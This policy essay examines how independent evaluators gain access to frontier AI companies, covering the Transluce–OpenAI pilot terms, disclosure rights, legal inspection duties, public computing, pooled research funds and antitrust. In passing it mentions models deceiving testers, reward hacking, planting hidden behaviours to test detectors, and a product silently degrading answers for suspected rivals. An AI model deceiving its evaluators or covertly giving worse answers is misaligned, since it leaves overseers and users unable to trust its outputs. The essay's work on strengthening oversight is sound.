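Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. During the six-week pilot, Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

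OpenAI must approve each embedded employee and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. States have a similar power to object to individual nuclear inspectors. It would be a problem if OpenAI used its power to exclude someone for an earlier critical report. Transluce could guard against that by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and the type of reason it gave.

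The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most restrictive term. If, hypothetically, Transluce found that a released model deceived its testers in 1 percent of conversations and an internal-only model did so in 8 percent, the public report could include only the first figure. Transluce may say publicly that OpenAI's redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but a similar statement about the internal-only model would hint at the result it cannot publish. Transluce and OpenAI could easily disagree about how much Transluce may say.

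OpenAI has some reason for the ban, because results from an unfinished model could reveal its abilities to competitors or be out of date by the time the model is released. But the Hugging Face incident involved an unfinished model. A better term would delay publication until the model's release or for a fixed number of months, whichever came first.

The 8 percent figure would at least reach the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the complete findings. The committee is a more useful recipient than a public relations department because it can delay a launch, but it has a conflict of interest because the Foundation holds a stake in OpenAI.

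### The right to disclose constraints

An evaluator with a weak agreement can still produce an honest report if it can tell readers what the company withheld. Suppose evaluators publish 100 reports, and in 40 of them the company has removed evidence that mattered to the conclusion. Readers can tell which 60 are complete if the evaluators are allowed to disclose the removals. Otherwise all 100 reports look the same, and a careful reader has to distrust every one.

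Disclosure also gives the company a reason to redact less. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both mentioned Anthropic's redactions in their headlines. Epoch AI lacked the right to disclose in the FrontierMath case, where its contract required it to keep OpenAI's funding secret.

Apollo Research cannot publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistaken remark, but also lets it block a true one that Apollo Research cannot confirm. Apollo Research has negotiated what it calls a "meta-transparency" right to say when OpenAI declines to attest and to explain how that limits its conclusions. Such rights can be hard to use. METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing the secret.

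Transluce will report its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluation organisations. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an assessment's independence, access and transparency. If several evaluators report on the same points, readers can compare their agreements, and an evaluator can refuse a bad term by pointing out that it falls below the common minimum. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can look for an evaluator that does not use it.

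### Whether the pilots meet the pledge

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of the four can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI employees discuss their work.

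OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo Research can talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That makes the evaluators a poor choice for an employee who wants to raise a concern about their manager, especially after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says the company objected to how he communicated with METR.

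Mowshowitz thinks the pilots are good news, with credible partners and useful questions, and notes that no one forced OpenAI to run them. But he concludes that they do not meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and did not mention the pledge, which he reads as a sign that the company may be retreating from it.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on an approved list.

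Starting small is a reasonable way to find out whether the computers, rooms and legal terms work, but that is a better reason for the six-week limit than for the approved list of employees. OpenAI can already screen the evaluators and ask for redactions, so the list adds fairly little protection for its secrets, mainly by limiting what an evaluator might remember and take to a rival. It also means evaluators may never hear from the employee who knows what is wrong. OpenAI could keep the list for detailed technical briefings and let any employee raise a safety concern in private.

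### Dependence on the next invitation

OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while negotiating access for the broader assessment. It receives no fee, but it could lose the access it needs for future work.

In one encouraging case, Anthropic let METR work inside the company for eleven weeks, three months after METR had publicly criticised its risk report. The report, published in February, relied on a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models. In May, METR (2026) found the sample too small to show much and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It judged the evidence inadequate, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

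So an evaluator does not always lose access after a critical review. But METR is perhaps the best-known organisation of its kind, and shutting it out would have attracted attention. A less prominent evaluator would have more reason to be careful. Anthropic might also have reacted differently if METR had rejected the company's conclusion as well as its evidence.

METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and is funded by donations, so no single company can put it out of business. But there are so few frontier developers that an evaluator who loses access to one can no longer examine a large part of the field. Companies could also favour evaluators whose methods happen to find few problems, a form of industrial selection that involves no payment.

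Agreeing on several assessments at once would weaken this pressure, because the company could not wait for the first report before deciding whether to allow a second assessment. The agreement should also limit early withdrawal. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that let a developer leave an assessment before publication. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the most important findings. If an evaluator has to accept one, it should at least be free to announce that the company withdrew.

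### Legal duties to admit evaluators

In nuclear power, banking and meat production, the law gives inspectors access without the company's consent, and the company cannot end it because of a bad report. Voluntary assessment penalises the companies that agree to it, because they risk embarrassing findings and demands for documents in lawsuits, while a developer that admits no evaluators avoids both.

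Current rules for AI companies fall well short of this. Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. A company can skip this step if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. Because the duty concerns tests of models, a company could meet it by giving evaluators remote access, without showing anyone its monitoring system or training records. Signing is also optional, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

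The EU's AI Act itself contains a stronger power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access that can include source code, and fine a company that refuses. The Commission can use this power when a company's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It therefore resembles an investigation more than the continuous presence that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

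In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. However, the developer picks the auditor, and a company with a vague framework may pass easily. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, comes closest to the September pledges.

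Government evaluators would not need the company to invite them back, but they would depend on the government, which might want to protect a favoured company or punish a critic. Legal access also does not guarantee public reports. US bank examiners' reports, for example, are confidential. OpenAI's point about missing standards has some merit too. If a law fixed detailed procedures now, evaluators could end up spending their time on outdated checks. Few organisations are qualified to do the work. A law could avoid many of these problems by guaranteeing access, protection from retaliation and a public summary, while letting evaluators choose their methods.

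### Questions for judging an agreement

Few evaluators will get every term they want. The right to disclose their constraints is probably the last one they should give up, because it lets readers allow for the others. These questions apply to any agreement, voluntary or legally required:

- Who chose the subject of the assessment, and can the evaluator pursue an unexpected finding outside it?
- Can the evaluator test the models and systems directly, or does it work from data that the company selected?
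- Can any employee speak to the evaluator in private, and has the company promised in writing not to punish honest answers?
- Will the evaluator publish a list of the requests that the company refused?
- Does the redaction right cover only trade secrets and dangerous details, or everything non-public? Who settles a dispute about it?
- When, if ever, can the evaluator publish results about internal-only models?
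- Does the unredacted report go to someone who can stop a training run or a launch, and does that person gain financially if the company grows?
- Can the company withdraw before publication, or refuse a second assessment without giving a reason?
- Do the evaluators have fees, shares, job offers or takeover talks involving the company or its rivals, and how soon may they go to work for one of them?
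- By what date must the company say publicly which recommendations it will follow?

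## Public computing, separate funds and competition policy

Safe harbours, whistleblower laws and agreements with evaluators protect researchers who still depend on a company. Public computing, pooled research funds and competition policy would reduce that dependence by giving researchers machines, money, models or jobs that no single company controls.

### Three public computing programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing power, data and models that universities, federal agencies and companies provide. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in January 2024, and it reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026). In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. According to Grantexec's *Foundations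 for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the award covers coordination but not research or new machines, so NAIRR's capacity still depends on what its partners contribute. The NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). In 2023 a federal task force had asked for much more funding, $2.6 billion over six years.

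California wants a state-owned public computing cluster but has not funded it. SB 53, the state's AI safety law, calls for a plan for this cluster, CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. The CalCompute section takes effect only once the legislature provides money, according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database. The state left CalCompute out of its 2026 budget, and an independent group then organised the planning consortium with the responsible agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). The consortium's report, which SB 53 requires, is due by 1 January 2027, and a project on Manifund has sought private donations to write it. The law also lets the university accept private donations for the cluster and does not exclude AI companies as donors.

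Britain's AI Research Resource already has two working machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and its first stage cost £250 million. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* that 43 universities have used the resource for 414 projects. In April 2026 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that Isambard-AI had about 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn about 1,024 Intel chips. The government plans to expand the programme twentyfold by 2030, but expansion can run late. The University of Cambridge had announced that its capacity would increase sixfold by spring 2026, but Narayan's April figures for Dawn were unchanged from the previous July.

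### What a public supercomputer can test

Each of Isambard-AI's chips is roughly equivalent to one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 and 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Isambard-AI therefore has between

5,448 ÷ 2,500,000 ≈ 0.2 percent and 5,448 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.5 percent

of DeepMind's computing power. The planned expansion may not close the gap. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Even if a leading company's computing power only doubled each year, it would grow 32-fold in five years, while the British programme grew 20-fold.

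Many safety experiments need far less than a frontier training run, however. Suppose each Isambard-AI chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that. The whole machine then performs

5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a short piece of text). This gives rough training times for four projects.

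| Project | Operations | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune 100 copies of an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 100 million tokens each | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 32 minutes |
| Train a model with 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²² | 6 hours |
| Repeat a training run the size of GPT-4's | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 15 weeks |
| Train a model at SB 53's threshold for a frontier developer | 10²⁶ | 17 months |

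With a million H100s, a company could do the last of these in about three days.

The fine-tuning project would let researchers plant a different hidden behaviour in each copy and see which detection methods found it. Training small models from scratch would let them compare training methods and check which ones led to deception. Failed runs and testing would add to these times, but both projects would still fit on a shared machine. The two largest projects would not fit, because hundreds of other projects need the same chips. Researchers therefore could not use Isambard-AI to find out whether a dangerous tendency appears only in frontier models.

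Safety researchers also have to compete with businesses for time on Isambard-AI. Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund can each receive up to a million chip-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. A million chip-hours would occupy the entire machine for nearly eight days. Salmon reports that an official evaluation found enough capacity during the period it studied, but also early signs that demand was reaching the machines' limits. Reserving a share of the time for safety research would protect it from this competition.

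In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for British safety research, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $50 million a year would keep about 2,300 chips running continuously, two fifths as many as Isambard-AI has. Researchers at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College are among the intended users, but Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) says the company had not yet explained how it would divide the computing. Nvidia sells chips to frontier developers, so it would lose sales if safety research led them to train fewer models. If a public body allocated the computing, Nvidia could not favour projects that suited it.

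Public computing gives researchers an alternative to donated computing, but not access to Claude's weights. It also would not easily have replaced the roughly $400,000 in model credits that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI supplied those credits for free, and METR spent them on a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). An independent fund could have paid for the credits or for another company's model.

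### Keeping donors away from the choice of projects

A company that funds researchers directly can choose the project and refuse to renew the grant after an unwelcome result. In a well-designed pooled fund, several donors pay into one account, a board they do not appoint sets the priorities, and outside reviewers rank the proposals. Researchers' contracts with the fund give donors no right to see or delay the results. Donors can still stop paying, so the fund needs multi-year commitments. A legally required levy also removes that threat, but it makes the fund dependent on the government that collects it.

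The Health Effects Institute in Boston has worked this way since 1980. It gets roughly half its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers, and its sponsors have no seats on its board. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of a Harvard study that had linked fine-particle pollution to early deaths. The reanalysis supported the link, even though this finding went against the vehicle makers' interests.

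A fund's rules have to cover every grant, including small or urgent ones, so that donors cannot get around its independent board. The American tobacco companies' Council for Tobacco Research had a board of outside scientists, but company lawyers selected some "special projects" without going through the board.

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, is one of the closest examples in AI of a separate fund. In February 2026, OpenAI added £5.6 million, the total reached £27 million, and the project announced its first 60 grants. Some researchers could also get computing from Amazon's cloud business. Expert reviewers assess the proposals. OpenAI said its money would pay for more of the projects that had already passed this review and would not influence the selection.

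That arrangement prevents OpenAI from choosing a project directly. But the advisers named at the launch included Zico Kolter, who also sat on OpenAI's board. He may have given excellent advice, and few people know the field as well. A fund that takes money from OpenAI could still keep the company's directors out of grant decisions, or at least disclose when they recuse themselves.

Several companies helped to start the AI Safety Fund, and the Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran it at first. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, took over, which brought the fund closer to them. Koopman (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab* that three frontier developers are also backing a new British laboratory. Its independence will depend on who appoints the director and whether the backers can see results before publication.

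#### A levy on AI companies

Italy has a levy of this kind for medicine. It charges drug companies 5 percent of what they spend promoting their products to doctors, and its medicines agency has used part of the money for independent clinical research. For AI, a levy of 0.1 percent on the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026 would raise about $50 million, more than the Alignment Project had raised from all its donors by February.

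In California, a state report of November 2026 similarly recommends funding CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations, according to StateScoop. The state has until January 2028 to certify these organisations, so the surcharge might raise little for some time. The report also recommends making independent testing compulsory at every stage of a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If testing remained voluntary, companies could avoid the surcharge by refusing to be tested, and those that accepted testing would bear the whole cost.

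A levy could also take computing instead of money. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that companies devote a minimum share of their computing to transparent safety research. Gan models where this computing should come from. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but does not delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models. Which option causes the smaller loss depends on how much customers would gain from the new capabilities.

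In the model's main scenario, moving computing from customers to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These starting risks are assumptions, and the benefit depends on how much extra research reduces the danger. Even if the model is right, the computing would not support independent research unless people outside the company chose the experiments and could publish the results.

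### A research commons

Some researchers want a new institution as well as grants. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a "research commons" shared by universities, companies and public bodies. It would offer frontier-scale computing, technical staff and access to leading models, so that researchers could do important work without joining a private laboratory. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it.

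Konwinski argues that safety comes from letting many people find and correct mistakes. He cites an Anthropic policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. The policy could have especially harmed safety research, because a tester mistaken for a competitor would have unknowingly received worse answers and reported them as a weakness of the model.

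A commons would also employ people, so a researcher who lost a job at a frontier developer could continue technical work without having to find a rival developer willing to hire them. However, Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes scarcity will push its researchers towards methods the companies overlook. They may find some, but they still could not learn how a much larger model behaves unless someone in the commons could train or obtain one.

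Critics have two more serious objections. If the commons released powerful models openly, it could not recall them after someone found a dangerous use. If it trained its own frontier models, it might become another competitor in the race it was supposed to study. A commons could avoid much of this risk by studying existing models and keeping dangerous ones on secure servers. But it would then need an access committee, which might turn away the same inconvenient researchers that companies do.

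The other objection is that a commons can subsidise the companies. In 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two American research groups, criticised the plans for NAIRR, arguing that renting infrastructure from large technology companies would strengthen those companies. NAIRR's reliance on corporate partners suggests the concern was reasonable. Publicly owned machines would reduce this problem, although most of the money would still go to a chip maker such as Nvidia.

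### Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers

Competition policy deals with the companies themselves. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested in the developers for equity and, in some cases, a share of revenue. Some also had rights to be consulted, to exercise certain controls or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services and gave those partners sensitive technical and business information.

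The FTC staff warned that such terms could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and hire engineers, raise the cost of changing cloud supplier, and give the partners information their rivals lacked. The report did not find that the partnerships broke the law, and it did not examine safety research.

Authorities have since left the partnerships largely alone. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had already decided in 2024 that Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, and it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025. That month, in a case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department dropped a demand that Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, because a forced sale might have unintended consequences. In September 2025 the judge in that case barred Google from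 making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app. The ban helps competing chatbots reach customers but gives researchers no new access.

Korinek and Vipra want regulators to look closely at acquisitions and other ties between AI developers and their suppliers. They also argue, in a case summarised in Economic Policy, for non-discrimination rules that would stop a dominant AI provider from deciding arbitrarily who can use its technology. Such a rule might help safety researchers more than a new competitor would. A company that sold businesses access to its model could not refuse a university laboratory merely because the laboratory had published criticism. The company could still block misuse, so a regulator would have to decide whether a jailbreak test was misuse or research.

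### Would more competitors make research safer?

More developers would give researchers more places to work and more models to compare. Suppose each company has an 80 percent chance of refusing a particular kind of study, and the companies decide independently. With five companies, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent. With ten, it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent. But the gain would disappear if all ten adopted the same restrictive terms.

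Competition can also weaken safety. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding teams to a race can increase the danger, and there is some evidence of the same pressure in practice. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. In older industries, low profits sometimes go with worse safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 US airlines and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small.

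The comparison between airlines and AI is loose, because airlines faced safety regulation and would have lost customers if their planes crashed often. Competition might improve AI safety where customers can recognise it. A bank choosing between two AI agents has a reason to pay for the one that leaks less data, but much less reason to pay for research on dangers that would mostly harm other people. More competition therefore seems likely to help research on everyday reliability and discourage research into rare disasters, unless regulators require every company to do that research.

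#### Antitrust law and agreements on safety

Antitrust law can make AI companies wary of agreeing on safety measures. If the five frontier developers agreed to keep their models' reasoning readable, they might have to give up a design that performed better. A customer or an excluded rival could call this an agreement to limit competition. The companies could answer that the agreement prevents a disaster, but American courts do not accept safety as a general defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot defend a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

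Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of technical cooperation between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after they and Daimler had used technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. AI companies could likewise agree on a weak safety test and present it as an industry standard.

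Companies may also exaggerate the legal risk when they do not want to cooperate. Antitrust law does not generally prevent competitors from warning each other about a dangerous flaw. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Congress later added an exemption for it. Agreements to delay a model or avoid a profitable design are much riskier legally. An unsure company can ask the Justice Department to review a proposed agreement, and a government could remove more of the risk by imposing such limits itself.

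### Combining the remedies

| Remedy | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who decides on publication? | Who employs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing | Replaces some donated computing | Helps with open models only | No change | No change |
| Pooled fund or levy | Donors no longer choose projects | Can buy ordinary access | Protects the fund's own grantees | Can pay researchers outside companies |
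| Research commons | Depends on its donors | Helps with open models and any that companies share | Protects its own staff | Adds an employer |
| More competitors | May add sponsors | Adds models, but no right to study any of them | No change | Adds employers |
| Non-discrimination rule | No change | Protects access to products on sale | No change | No change |

Public computing works best with an independent fund, because research groups need engineers and model credits as well as chips. A non-discrimination rule would help the fund's grantees spend those credits on any model they want to test. None of the five remedies stops a frontier developer from holding back its own employees' papers, or gives outsiders a right to examine internal-only models. Researchers would still need the whistleblower laws and evaluation agreements for both problems.

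Some of these policies could work against each other. If competition reduced companies' profits, a levy on profits would raise less money just when companies might be cutting their own safety research. A levy on computing would be steadier, but the fund would grow with the industry, and its managers might become reluctant to support research that argued for slowing the industry down. A fixed annual contribution would avoid both problems, as long as the government raised it with inflation. Strict limits on partnerships with cloud companies could also reduce the computing those companies donate to NAIRR, which would then need public money to replace it.

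The sharpest conflict is between competition and cooperation on safety. A broad antitrust exemption would let developers agree on precautions, but they could also use it to agree on restrictive terms for outside researchers or to stop hiring one another's staff. In 2010 Google, Apple, Intel and three other technology companies settled a Justice Department case over similar agreements not to recruit each other's employees. A narrower exemption could let companies share test results and agree on safeguards, with a government official present, while leaving hiring and researchers' access fully subject to antitrust law.
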